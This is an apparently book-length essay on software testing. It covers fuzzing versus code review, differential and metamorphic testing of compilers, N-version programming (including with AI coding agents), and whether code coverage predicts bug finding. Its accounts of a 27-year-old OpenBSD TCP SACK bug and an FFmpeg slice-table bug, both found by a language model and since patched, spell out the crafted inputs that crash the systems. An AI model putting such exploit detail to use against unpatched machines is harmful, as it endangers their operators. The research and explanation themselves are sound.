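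The totals also omit faults that cause no crash or sanitizer report. A fuzzer testing the vacation program would probably have tried a negative number of days within seconds, but the program would have calculated a negative price and kept running. The 14 reviewers noticed the problem because they knew what the program was for. Fuzzers have found wrong answers in other software, notably compilers, but only with a different kind of oracle. Even in C and C++ programs, fuzzers find some faults more easily than others. Shirai and colleagues cite a test of 13 fuzzers on more than 100 deliberately inserted vulnerabilities, in which the fuzzers did best on memory corruption and mismanaged resources, and worse on errors in numerical calculation.

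Fuzzers find many memory errors and crashes that survive code review as projects actually practise it. Often only one or two people review a change, and they mainly check whether it works. The fuzzers' finds are therefore weak evidence about what careful reviewers could catch if they had more time and were looking for bugs. A fair comparison would give the same code to reviewers and to a fuzzer, each working without the other's results, and count what each found, but no published study appears to have done this.

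### A 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD

Language models have since made it possible to test what a more persistent reader can find. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe using a model from their company, Anthropic, to search for unknown vulnerabilities. They placed a program and its source code on an isolated system and asked the model to find a security flaw. The model read the code, picked out a possible fault, and ran the program to check it. It could repeat this as many times as needed before it reported a bug or stopped without finding one. The researchers started many such runs, each focused on a different file, beginning with the files the model had rated most likely to contain bugs.

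One of the bugs it found was in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The bug was in the code for TCP, the protocol that computers use to send data reliably over the internet. TCP numbers the bytes it sends, and the receiver acknowledges those that arrive. In the original design, the receiver could acknowledge data only up to the first gap, so the sender might resend a lot of data that had already arrived. An extension called SACK, for selective acknowledgement, lets the receiver also report a range of bytes received beyond the gap. The bug involves SACK, which OpenBSD added in 1998.

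1. The sender keeps a list of "holes", the ranges that it has sent but the receiver has not acknowledged. Suppose it has sent bytes 1 to 20, and the receiver has acknowledged 1 to 10 and 15 to 20. The list then contains one hole, 11 to 14.
2. When the receiver acknowledges another range, the sender deletes or shrinks any holes that the range covers. If the range starts above the highest byte acknowledged so far, which is 20 here, there must be a new gap, so the sender adds a hole to the end of the list.
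3. The code checks that the end of the range is plausible, but it does not check the start. This seems harmless, because acknowledging bytes −5 to 10 has the same effect as acknowledging 1 to 10.
4. If a single range deletes the only hole and also adds a new one, the code tries to attach the new hole to the one it has just deleted. It writes to an invalid address, and the whole machine crashes.
5. That looks impossible. To delete the hole, the range must start at 11 or lower, and to add a new one, it must start above 20.
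6. But TCP's byte numbers have only 32 bits and return to zero after about 4.3 billion. To decide which of two numbers comes first, OpenBSD subtracts one from the other and looks at the sign of the result. This works if the numbers are less than 2³¹ apart, as they always are in honest traffic.
7. An attacker can send a range that starts at 2³¹ + 18. Subtracting 11 gives 2³¹ + 7, which is too large for a signed 32-bit number and wraps around to a negative one, so the code concludes that the start is below 11. Subtracting 20 gives 2³¹ − 2, which just fits and stays positive, so the code concludes that the start is also above 20.

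Anyone who could connect to an OpenBSD machine over TCP could use this bug to crash it as often as they liked. In March, OpenBSD (2026) issued a patch that adds the missing two-line check on the start of the range.

Human experts had studied this code. Plevinsky and Vainshtein examined several SACK implementations for the security company Check Point and reported a different flaw in OpenBSD's in *TCP SACK Security Issue in OpenBSD* (2019). Each step of the 1998 bug is easy to follow once pointed out, but to find it, a reader has to consider that a condition could occur even though ordinary arithmetic rules it out.

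It is less clear whether anyone had fuzzed the same code. Carlini and colleagues say that both fuzzers and human reviewers had missed a 16-year-old bug that the model found in the video library FFmpeg, but they do not say this of the OpenBSD bug. A coverage-guided fuzzer would probably have struggled with it. In the example above, at most nine of the 4.3 billion possible starting numbers satisfy both conditions. More would do so on a real connection with more data in transit, but the fuzzer would also need to have opened the connection and left exactly one hole in the list. Coverage would not help much either, because ordinary traffic deletes and adds holes all the time. The fuzzer would already have recorded both edges, so it would have no signal that taking them together was progress.

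### Reading with an oracle

The search of OpenBSD that found the SACK bug took about a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000, and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the bug cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run that would be.

Carlini and colleagues also tried their models on roughly a thousand projects from OSS-Fuzz, with one run at each of about 7,000 entry points. They graded the worst crash from each run on a scale from 1, a basic crash, to 5, complete control of the program. Two earlier models reached the first level in 150 to 175 cases and the second in about 100. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at those two levels and reached the fifth on ten fully patched programs. Fuzzers had already tested these projects, so the results omit the bugs that fuzzing had already removed. This biases them in the opposite direction from OSS-Fuzz's totals,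 which omit the bugs that reviewers had caught.

These results suggest that machine search is not always better than reading code. Fuzzers outperformed human reviewers partly because they were persistent and had an oracle that could confirm a failure, and a language model can have both advantages. It can make a thousand attempts on one project and run the program to check its guesses. For memory errors, AddressSanitizer can provide the confirmation. When Anthropic sent the makers of the Firefox browser 112 bugs found by an earlier model, all of them were real. Unlike a fuzzer, a language model can also work out what the code is supposed to do and use that to construct an unlikely input deliberately, instead of waiting for a mutation to produce it.

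Fuzzing remains much cheaper per attempt. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) argues that running the best models continuously over large projects is too expensive for most developers, and that scanners based only on such models often report bugs that aren't real. Kilian and Ingram work at Google, which runs OSS-Fuzz, so they may favor fuzzing, but a thousand model runs for $20,000 come to about $20 each, while a fuzzer can make a thousand attempts in a second. Google now combines the two methods. When OSS-Fuzz finds a memory error in a C or C++ project, an AI system called CodeMender reads the code, looks for the cause and writes a patch. During the current trial, a Google engineer reviews each patch before the project's developers receive it.

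## How can a test detect a wrong answer when nobody knows the right one?

A fuzzer can recognise a crash without knowing what the program is for because, as McKeeman (1998) writes in *Differential Testing for Software*, "A crash is never the right answer." A wrong answer gives no such signal. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues describe the oracle problem as the challenge of distinguishing a program's correct behaviour on a given input from potentially incorrect behaviour.

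A person can work out the right answers by hand for a few inputs and store them with the test, but not for the millions of inputs a fuzzer generates. Testers have found two methods that don't require knowing the right answer, because they look for contradictions between answers. Differential testing gives the same input to several programs that should agree. Metamorphic testing gives related inputs to one program and checks whether its outputs are related as they should be.

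### One input, several programs

McKeeman tested C compilers at the computer maker DIGITAL. A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run. If it mistranslates a correct program, the program misbehaves, and its programmer will probably search the source code for a mistake that isn't there. Because several teams write C compilers to the same published standard, a tester can compile one program with each of them, run the results and compare the outputs. If the outputs differ, at least one compiler is suspect.

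Random characters make poor tests because a compiler rejects them almost immediately. McKeeman therefore generated inputs at seven levels of quality, from random characters up to programs that compile, run and print their results. Even the lower-quality inputs exposed bugs. One compiler crashed on the number 1E1000, and another rejected the valid expression `1==1==1`. Ten nested pairs of parentheses produced a false error message, a hundred crashed the compiler, and ten thousand brought down the server. One compiler also gave a wrong answer for `x != 0 ? x/x : 1`, which means "x divided by x, or 1 if x is zero" and should always equal 1.

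A typical failing program had 500 to 600 lines, too many for a developer to search. McKeeman's system shortened it automatically by removing a statement or simplifying an expression, checking whether the failure remained, and undoing the change if it did not. This often took 10,000 or more compilations but usually left only a few lines. Developers were still unenthusiastic. A typical reply was "Nobody would do that", much like the attitude McIlroy remembered at Bell Labs. McKeeman concedes that developers who already had a long list of customers' bugs to fix had a point, and recommends the method for software with few known errors.

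Differential testing also produces false alarms when a specification allows more than one answer. The C standard often does, and this was the main obstacle to testing compilers automatically.

### Csmith

Some C operations, such as adding two signed integers whose sum is too large for the type, have "undefined behaviour". The C standard gives no meaning to a program that performs one, so the compiler may do anything with it. Other behaviour is "unspecified", which means the compiler may choose among several options, such as the order in which to evaluate a function's arguments. The 1999 standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour. If a test program depends on any of them, two correct compilers can produce different results.

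*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) presents Csmith, which generates random C programs that each have only one correct output. Csmith avoids some hazards by the way it writes programs, for instance by giving every variable an initial value. As it writes, it tracks where each pointer (a variable that holds a memory address) may point, and it discards any new code that would use an invalid pointer. Where arithmetic might overflow, it inserts a call to a small function that checks the numbers first. These precautions account for most of the complexity of Csmith's 40,000 lines of code.

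A test then runs as follows.

1. Csmith generates a program that ends by printing a checksum of its global variables, which will almost certainly change if any of them has the wrong value.
2. Several compilers translate the program, or one compiler does so with different settings.
3. The tester runs all the translations, with a time limit because about 10% of the programs never finish.
4. If the checksums differ, the tester presumes that the majority is right and investigates the compilers in the minority.

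One of the bugs appears in this short function:

```
int foo(void) {
    signed char x = 1;
    unsigned char y = 255;
    return x > y;
}
```

The function should return 0, because 1 is not greater than 255. When compiled with the version of the GCC compiler that came with Ubuntu Linux 8.04.1, it returned 1. The compiled code had probably compared 1 with −1, because the eight bits that represent 255 in an unsigned byte represent −1 in a signed one. Turning off the compiler's optimisations, the usual remedy, did not help. The standard version of GCC did not have the bug, which suggests that one of Ubuntu's many patches introduced it.

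In three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. GCC's developers gave 25 of the bugs their highest priority, which meant fixing them before a new release. Although Csmith's random programs look nothing like human ones, some of the bugs they exposed also affected real applications. On at least eight occasions, application developers encountered and reported a bug that Csmith had already found. Yang and colleagues estimate that each bug cost less than $1,000 to find, including salaries.

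The Csmith researchers also tested CompCert, a compiler whose developers have proved mathematically that its main stages preserve a program's meaning. Csmith found six bugs in the unproved part that first processes the source code. One affected the expression `-1 <= (1 && x)`. The part in parentheses is either 0 or 1, so the expression should give 1, but CompCert's translation gave 0. CompCert also generated an instruction containing a number too large for its 16-bit field, because the formal description of the processor left out that limit. A later tool in the chain caught the error. In about six years of processor time, Csmith found no optimisation bugs in the proved stages, though it had found them in every other compiler. The proof seems to have prevented bugs in the stages it covered, while testing found mistakes in what the proof left out or assumed.

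Some programs can disagree on any input without either being wrong. A static analyser, for example, predicts what values a program's variables can have without running the program, and two good analysers will approximate differently. *Csmith testing* (Cuoq, 2012) describes how Cuoq's team tested the analyser Frama-C. They changed it so that it could follow a Csmith program exactly and predict the checksum, then compared the prediction with the compiled program's output. Since this mode made no approximations, it could not reveal faults in how Frama-C approximates. To find those, the team had Frama-C insert its ordinary predictions, such as "this variable lies between 61 and 73", into the program as checks, then ran the program to see whether they held.

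### When programs share a mistake

If most of the programs make the same mistake, a majority vote flags the correct ones as wrong, and if all of them make it, the test detects nothing. Engineers had already faced this problem in N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the finished system runs all the versions and takes a vote. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control the slats and flaps on its wings, and disconnected the system if their outputs differed too much. The case for this design assumes that the versions fail independently. If two programs each fail on one input in a thousand and their failures are independent, both fail on only one input in a million.

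Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. At two American universities, 27 students each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. The researchers accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been tested extensively.

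The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst gave the right results in 99% of the tests. If program i fails with probability pᵢ and the failures are independent, the probability that no program fails on a given test is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇),

and the probability that exactly one fails is

P₁ = P₀ · (p₁/(1 − p₁) + p₂/(1 − p₂) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)).

The probability that two or more programs fail on the same test is therefore 1 − P₀ − P₁. With the failure rates that Knight and Leveson measured, this would happen in about 126 tests in a million. It actually happened in 1,255, about ten times as many, and in two tests eight programs failed at once.

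Some of the students made the same mistake in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. The points do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, but these students checked for only one of the two. One program failed 231 times for this reason and another 37 times, and whenever the second failed, so did the first. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people working separately go wrong in the same places.

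This result only partly undermines differential testing, because two programs that fail on the same input can give different wrong answers, which a comparison will reveal. The students' programs produced only yes-or-no values, so any two wrong values for the same question were identical. A 32-bit checksum has about 4.3 billion possible values, so two compilers with unrelated faults will hardly ever print the same wrong one. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers do so. They think this is because most of the bugs were in the optimising stages, which work on an internal form of the program that differs greatly between compilers. But if all the compilers' developers had misread the standard in the same way, the checksums would have agreed and the researchers would have missed the error.

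Language models make it easy to obtain many versions of a program, which has revived interest in the question. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with programs written by AI agents in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. In the million tests that followed, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them. Using different programming languages did little to prevent shared failures. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages that had both failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

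Majority voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. However, more than half of the single-program average comes from one bad program that failed 10,469 times, which two better ones can easily outvote. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covered a broader set of tasks, with 224 programming problems and twelve models. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have brought. When the same model had written all the programs, voting achieved less than 30% of the improvement expected from independent failures.

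### One program, several inputs

Often there is no second program to compare with. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) proposed making new tests from those a program appears to have passed. Suppose a route planner reports that the shortest route from A to B is 34 kilometres long. A tester can easily check that the roads exist, but confirming that no shorter route exists would mean solving the whole problem again. It is much easier to ask the planner for the shortest route from B to A. If all the roads are two-way and the planner answers 36 kilometres, the tester can tell that at least one answer is wrong without knowing which.

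The rule that both directions have the same length is a metamorphic relation, a statement of how the output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a known way. The usual illustration is the sine function, which satisfies

sin(x) = sin(π − x)

for every x. A program can calculate the sine from the series x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − …, whose later terms matter more as x moves away from zero. Suppose a careless programmer stops after three terms. For x = 1, the function returns 1 − 0.1667 + 0.0083 = 0.8417. The true value is 0.8415, so the result looks plausible, and a test at 0 or π/6, where people know the sine by heart, would also pass. But π − 1 is about 2.1416, and for this input the function returns 2.1416 − 1.6370 + 0.3754 = 0.8800. The two outputs should be equal apart from a small rounding error, and they differ by almost 0.04. The tester has found the fault without knowing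 the sine of either number.

However, the relation cannot detect every fault. The table compares this function with one that doubles the correct sine and one that reverses its sign.

| Function | Output for 1 | Output for π − 1 | Relation holds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct sine | 0.8415 | 0.8415 | yes |
| series cut short | 0.8417 | 0.8800 | no |
| sine doubled | 1.6829 | 1.6829 | yes |
| sign reversed | −0.8415 | −0.8415 | yes |

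No choice of x will expose the last two, because doubling both sides of a true equation, or reversing their signs, leaves it true. Another relation, sin²(x) + sin²(π/2 − x) = 1, catches the doubled function, for which the sum is 4, but misses the reversed one because squaring removes the sign. To catch the reversed function, the tester needs one value known in advance, such as sin(π/2) = 1.

A relation can reveal a fault that even a perfect check of the original answer would miss. Chen and colleagues describe a faulty program for solving systems of linear equations. It correctly solved a system of three equations, as substituting the solution into them would confirm. Reordering the equations should not change the solution, but when two of them were swapped, the program reported that no solution existed.

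The relation has to be true, and judging whether it is requires knowledge of the subject. The rule about routes fails in a city with one-way streets, where a correct planner would trigger repeated false alarms. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method generally depends on such knowledge, and they offer no general procedure for finding relations.

### Deleting code that never runs

Because a compiler's input is itself a program, a test can use a relation that requires almost no knowledge of what that program does. If part of a program does not run on a certain input, deleting that part should not change the program's output for that input. Le, Afshari and Su built a compiler test on this idea in *Compiler Validation via Equivalence Modulo Inputs* (2014). They call two programs P and Q equivalent modulo a set of inputs I if P(i) = Q(i) for every i in I, even if the programs differ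 on other inputs. Their tool, Orion, works in four steps.

1. Compile a program without optimisation, run it on the chosen inputs, and record its output and the lines that did not run.
2. Delete some of those lines at random to make a variant. About eight variants per program worked well.
3. Compile each variant at several levels of optimisation.
4. Run the results on the same inputs. If any output differs from the recorded one, the compiler has a bug.

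The deletions can expose bugs because a compiler has to produce code that works for every possible input, so lines that go unused on one input still affect how it optimises the rest. One of Orion's starting points was a small program from GCC's test suite. It passes three-byte records to a function that checks each value and calls `abort()`, which stops the program, if the value is wrong. All the values are right, so none of these calls runs, and every compiler that Le and colleagues tried compiled the program correctly.

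After Orion deleted some of the calls, the function was short enough for Clang, LLVM's C compiler, to copy its body into the place that called it, a common optimisation. According to LLVM's developers, another optimisation then combined the separate bytes of a record into one four-byte read. This read went past the end of the three-byte record, so a third optimisation treated it as undefined behaviour and left out the instructions that filled in the record. The developer who fixed the bug called it "very, very concerning".

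The method needs only one compiler, so mistakes shared by several compilers are not a problem. It also avoids Csmith's main difficulty, because deleting lines that never run cannot introduce undefined behaviour into a run that had none. Orion has only about 1,500 lines of code. The method does depend on an accurate record of which lines ran. The standard tool for recording this sometimes marks a loop as unused when part of it has run. Deleting such a loop would cause a false alarm, so Orion first checks that nothing inside the loop ran.

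In eleven months, Le and colleagues used Orion to file 195 bug reports for GCC and LLVM. Developers confirmed 147 of them as distinct bugs and had fixed 110 by March 2014. Of the confirmed bugs, 95 made the compiler produce wrong code, while the others made it crash or run extremely slowly. Orion found roughly 40 wrong-code bugs in GCC, about as many as Csmith had found over several years, even though developers had already fixed the bugs Csmith found. The two tools are complementary, since all but four of the 195 reports came from variants of programs that Csmith had generated. The group later added other methods, such as changing code that does run, and its project page at UC Davis now lists 1,602 bugs reported in GCC and LLVM, 1,007 of them fixed.

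### Why the developers' own tests had missed these bugs

GCC and LLVM both have large test suites, collections of programs with known correct results that developers run again whenever they change the compiler. Developers fix whatever a suite reveals, so after a while it finds only newly introduced bugs. The suites already ran most of the compilers' code, and Csmith's programs ran very little more of it, but they combined language features in unusual ways. A person who writes a test usually has one feature or one past bug in mind. Programs averaging 81 kilobytes, far longer than a typical handwritten test, exposed the largest number of distinct crashes, probably because more features can interact in a long program. The bug in Clang also came from an interaction, between two of the compiler's own optimisations.

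Random generators also have blind spots. *Random Testing for C and C++ Compilers with YARPGen* (Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr, 2020) observes that every generator eventually stops finding new bugs in a compiler, because the kinds of programs it writes don't exercise some parts of the compiler. Other methods found many more bugs in GCC and LLVM after Csmith had seemingly stopped finding them. YARPGen, the researchers' own generator, found more than 220 in those two compilers and Intel's. It wrote programs without loops. *Fuzzing Loop Optimizations in Compilers for C++ and Data-Parallel Languages*, by the same researchers, reports that YARPGen found another 122 bugs after they rebuilt it to test how compilers optimise loops.

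Fuzzing still finds new compiler bugs. *Discovering 100+ Compiler Defects in 72 Hours* (2026) describes a fuzzer that uses a language model and found 106 bugs in GCC and LLVM in three days. Developers have confirmed 76 of them. Compilers that have had less of this testing do much worse. SemiAnalysis' *Finding miscompiles for fun not profit* describes a three-day search, using AI-written tools, that found 40 programs mistranslated by ptxas, part of NVIDIA's software for its graphics chips. Csmith is also still useful for testing new compilers. Regehr (2026) discusses a test in which a C compiler written by the language model Claude mistranslated 14 of 101 programs generated by Csmith.

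Compilers suit these methods unusually well because a committee had written down what C programs mean, and several teams had built compilers to that standard. Most programs have neither a detailed specification nor another implementation to compare them with, so someone who understands their purpose has to supply a rule. For the vacation program in the experiment by Braz and colleagues, one such rule would be that buying vacation days must never leave an employee with more money. A fuzzer using that rule as its oracle could have caught the fault that most reviewers missed.

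## How much does code coverage say about the bugs that remain?

A fuzzer uses code coverage to decide which inputs to keep. Developers also use it to judge how thoroughly they have tested a program, but it is less reliable for that purpose. Its record is a fair standard for coverage measures for neural networks, since nobody should expect a substitute to work better than the original.

A test exposes a fault only if it reaches the faulty code, runs it with values that trigger the fault, and produces a failure that the oracle can detect. Coverage measures only whether tests reached the code. In the program that splits a restaurant bill, a test in which only Ann leaves early reaches the faulty division but divides by one, so nothing goes wrong. A fuzzer could trigger the Heartbleed fault but needed a check such as AddressSanitizer to detect it.

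### Faulty code that no test reached

Low coverage is a clear warning that faults may remain. Ubuntu Linux uses GStreamer to play videos and make thumbnails of them. OSS-Fuzz had been fuzzing GStreamer for seven years when a researcher at GitHub found 29 new vulnerabilities in it in December 2024. The project had only two active fuzz targets, which together ran about 19% of its code. OpenSSL has 139 fuzz targets, and the compression library bzip2 has 93% coverage. The researcher blames GStreamer's low coverage for the missed vulnerabilities, though he does not report how many of the 29 were in code that the fuzzer had never run.

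A coverage percentage also depends on which code the developers count. Poppler, which displays PDF files on Ubuntu, has a respectable coverage of about 60%. But Evince, the document viewer that uses Poppler, also opens DjVu files, using a separate library that the OSS-Fuzz build leaves out. GitHub's researchers found a critical vulnerability in that library that let an attacker take over a computer if the victim opened a malicious file. The library's untested code did not lower the percentage because it was not in the build.

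### Faulty code that tests reached

GitHub uses a small web server to show how a fault can survive full coverage. One of the server's functions subtracts a request's padding, which the sender chooses, from 4,312 and divides the request's length by the result. A fuzzer ran this function 1,910 times without a crash, because only a padding of 4,312 makes the divisor zero. The first run had already covered the line, so coverage did not direct the fuzzer to keep trying other values. If the fuzzer picks the padding at random from all 32-bit numbers, each run has about one chance in 4.3 billion of triggering the fault.

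According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), automated testing tools had run the line containing a 16-year-old bug in the video library FFmpeg five million times without catching the problem. Carlini and colleagues explain how the fault works. The video format H.264 divides each frame into slices made up of blocks of 16 by 16 pixels. When FFmpeg smooths the borders between blocks, it sometimes needs pixels from a neighbouring block, but only if both blocks belong to the same slice. To check this, it keeps a table of the slice number at each block's position.

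FFmpeg first fills this table with 65,535, the largest number that fits in its 16-bit entries, to mark each position as not yet belonging to any slice. The slice counter has 32 bits, and FFmpeg sets no limit on it. Real videos use only a few slices per frame, but an attacker can build a frame with 65,536 of them, numbered from 0 to 65,535. In the last slice, FFmpeg may check whether a block's left-hand neighbour belongs to the same slice even though the block has no left-hand neighbour. The table entry for the missing neighbour is still 65,535, which matches the current slice number. FFmpeg therefore treats the neighbour as real, writes outside the memory it is allowed to use, and crashes.

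The marker dates from 2003, and a code revision in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability, though Carlini and colleagues think an attacker would struggle to do more with it than cause a crash. Coverage could hardly have led a fuzzer to the vulnerability. Ordinary videos contain neighbours in the same slice and in different slices, so a fuzzer soon records both outcomes of the comparison. AFL's hit counts don't help either, because its highest bucket is "128 or more", so it counts a frame with 60,000 slices the same as one with 200. File size is another obstacle. According to GitHub, AFL limits inputs to 1 MB, which leaves only 16 bytes for each of the 65,536 slices.

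### Tracking values and context

One remedy is value coverage, which records the values that a variable has taken. A 32-bit variable has too many possible values to track individually, so the fuzzer groups them into buckets and treats the first value observed in each bucket as new coverage. Suppose one bucket for the web server's padding holds the values from 4,096 to 4,351, and the request contains the padding as a binary number. The values in this bucket differ only in their lowest byte, so once the fuzzer has saved an input from the bucket, it only has to get that byte right, which a random replacement does once in 256 tries. The buckets let the fuzzer detect partial progress, as the nested checks did in the "FUZZ" example.

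AFL++'s method of recording comparisons would not find this fault, because the server never compares the padding with anything. libFuzzer can track the numbers used in divisions, which would work here, but only for a whole file or function. GitHub's researcher wrote his own tool to track single variables. He advises using it only for variables that the input controls and that take part in critical operations, since tracking everything would produce a huge number of new "paths". Choosing these variables depends mostly on experience. For example, a tester would have thought to track FFmpeg's slice counter only if they already suspected it.

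Context-sensitive coverage addresses a different weakness, which is that a set of edges does not show the order in which the program took them. Suppose a program runs three plugins, A, B and C, from the same loop, and crashes only if they run in the order C, B, A. A fuzzer that has run the order A, B, C has recorded every edge between the loop and the plugins, so it would discard an input that runs C and then B. AFL++ has an option to combine each location with the few before it, so that "B after C" counts as new. The fuzzer then keeps the input and only needs to add A. Another option combines each edge with the list of functions the program is currently inside.

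These measures have many more items, so testers cannot expect to cover nearly all of them. GitHub's researcher aims for more than 90% of ordinary coverage but considers anything above 60% very good for the context-sensitive kind. Even at these levels of coverage, fuzzing cannot find some faults. One in the XML library libxml2 needs an input larger than 2 GB. Another, in Poppler, appears only after a counter has gone up about 4.3 billion times, which took 12 hours in a demonstration, far longer than a fuzzer's time limit for a single run.

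### Test suites with the same number of tests

Individual bugs show that coverage can mislead, but not how often it does. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, studied five Java programs of up to 724,000 lines and their developers' tests. They randomly combined these tests into 31,000 suites, in fixed sizes from 3 to 3,000 tests. They also made thousands of faulty copies of each program, called mutants, each with one small change such as a reversed condition. A suite "kills" a mutant if at least one test in the suite fails on it.

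The researchers ranked the suites by the share of the program's statements each ran and by the share of mutants each killed. They then measured how well the two rankings agreed, on a scale from −1 (opposite) through 0 (no relationship) to 1 (identical). Agreement was between 0.81 and 0.95 for every program. But a larger suite usually runs more code and kills more mutants, so size alone could produce much of this agreement. When they compared only suites of the same size, agreement always fell. For Joda Time, a library for dates and times, it fell from 0.85 to about zero. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85.

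Stricter kinds of coverage did no better, including one that closely resembles the measure US aviation rules require for the most critical flight software. Inozemtseva and Holmes conclude that coverage can identify under-tested parts of a program but should not be used as a quality target.

They also calculated a second score, the share of mutants a suite killed among those in the code it ran. This score measures how well a suite triggered and revealed faults in the code it reached, regardless of how much code that was. Among suites of equal size, its correlation with coverage was generally low. For the database HSQLDB, the correlation was negative (−0.35) even before the researchers took size into account, because the suites with more coverage ran a lot of code without checking it well. One would expect these results if coverage measures only whether tests reach the code.

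The study provoked several replies. *Should We Use Mutation Score Instead of Coverage* (2015), by a researcher who works with mutants, expresses concern about the discussions the study had set off on Hacker News and Reddit. *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014), presented at the same conference as the original study, points out that developers seldom compare many suites for one program and usually want to know whether the one suite they have is good enough. Across many open-source projects, statement coverage predicted the share of killed mutants better than more elaborate measures did.

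Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), including Holmes himself, re-examined how fault detection, coverage and the number of tests are related. They objected to comparing only suites of equal size, and found a very strong correlation between coverage and bug finding in their own experiments. Such comparisons call for caution because developers mostly raise coverage by adding tests, so holding the number of tests constant removes much of the effect that coverage might measure. Large random suites drawn from the same project also tend to cover similar amounts of code, which leaves little variation in coverage to correlate with bug finding.

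Both sides can be right because they answer different questions. A developer who raises coverage from 20% to 80% will probably catch more faults, whether because of the coverage itself or the additional tests. A researcher who proposes a new coverage criterion, for ordinary programs or for neural networks, has to show that it adds information beyond the number of tests, and comparing test suites of equal size is the right way to do that.

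### Fuzzers that cover more code

Mutants are artificial, and suites drawn at random from handwritten tests differ from what a fuzzer produces. Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022), in *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, used real bugs instead. They ran each of ten fuzzers on each of 24 programs 20 times, for 23 hours per run, which took about 13 years of processor time. The fuzzers produced 341,595 bug reports, which software and two engineers reduced to 235 distinct bugs.

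Within a campaign, coverage and the number of bugs found rose together, with an average correlation of 0.91. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, since both totals can only increase over time. To test whether coverage identifies the better fuzzer, the researchers ranked the ten fuzzers on each program by branches covered and by bugs found. The two rankings agreed only moderately, at about 0.50. Even when two fuzzers differed clearly on both measures, the one that covered more branches found fewer bugs on roughly one program in nine.

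Timing may explain some of the disagreement. In the first 15 minutes, the fuzzers covered most of the branches they would ever reach, but they kept finding bugs for hours. Böhme and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with random testing in which more than half of the bugs appeared during the last two thirds of the run, while branch coverage rose only from 90% to 94%.

The best defence of coverage so far is *In Bugs We Trust*, a 2026 follow-up by Madadi, Lee and colleagues. They suspected that the bug counts were themselves unreliable, because bugs are so rare that a few lucky finds can change the ranking of the fuzzers. To test this, they repeatedly split the programs at random into two halves, ranked the fuzzers on each half, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. They used the 2022 data from Google's FuzzBench platform and new data from Magma, a collection of programs into which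 researchers had put 138 known bugs.

| Ranking on one half | Ranking on the other half | FuzzBench | Magma |
|---|---|---|---|
| by coverage | by coverage | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| by bugs | by bugs | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| by coverage | by bugs | 0.63 | 0.61 |

On FuzzBench, a fuzzer's coverage on one half of the programs predicted its bug-finding rank on the other half better than its bug count on the first half did. On Magma, where bugs are more plentiful, coverage and bug count predicted the rank about equally well. The moderate agreement found in 2022 therefore seems partly due to noise in the bug counts. These results support using coverage to compare fuzzers across many programs, but they do not allow a developer to infer from one program's coverage how many bugs are left in it.

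Csmith, a generator of random C programs, had found hundreds of bugs in GCC and Clang, yet its programs added little to the coverage of the developers' own tests. Yang and colleagues had expected them to run large parts of the compilers that those tests missed. Adding 10,000 Csmith programs raised GCC's line coverage from 75.13% to 75.58% and its branch coverage from 46.26% to 47.11%. In Clang, the gains were 0.15 and 0.26 percentage points. The gain in GCC's branch coverage still amounts to 4,471 branches, so some of the bugs may have been in newly reached code. But Yang and colleagues regard the coverage experiment as a negative result. Their best guess is that line and branch coverage are too shallow, and that path or value coverage would have shown what Csmith's programs did differently.

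Böhme and colleagues still call coverage an excellent objective for a fuzzer, because bugs are too rare to guide its search. A fuzzer may run for hours without finding a bug, but it reaches new edges often enough to show which inputs are worth mutating.

### Estimating what is still unseen

If a fuzzer has found no bugs for a week, the coverage percentage is a poor basis for deciding whether to stop it, because some of the remaining code may be impossible to reach. A better clue is how often the fuzzer still encounters something rare. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* describes the Good-Turing estimate, which divides the number of items seen exactly once by the number of tests to estimate the chance that the next test will find something new.

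Suppose a fuzzer has run 1,000,000 random inputs, and 20 edges have each appeared in exactly one of them. The estimate is

20 / 1,000,000 = 0.00002,

so the fuzzer should reach about one new edge for every 50,000 further inputs.

This works because the next input comes from the same random process as the million already run, so it should find about as many new edges as one of those would have found if it had been run last. The new edges found by the last input are the ones that no other input took. Twenty edges were taken by exactly one input, so an input chosen at random from the million and run last would find 20/1,000,000 new edges on average.

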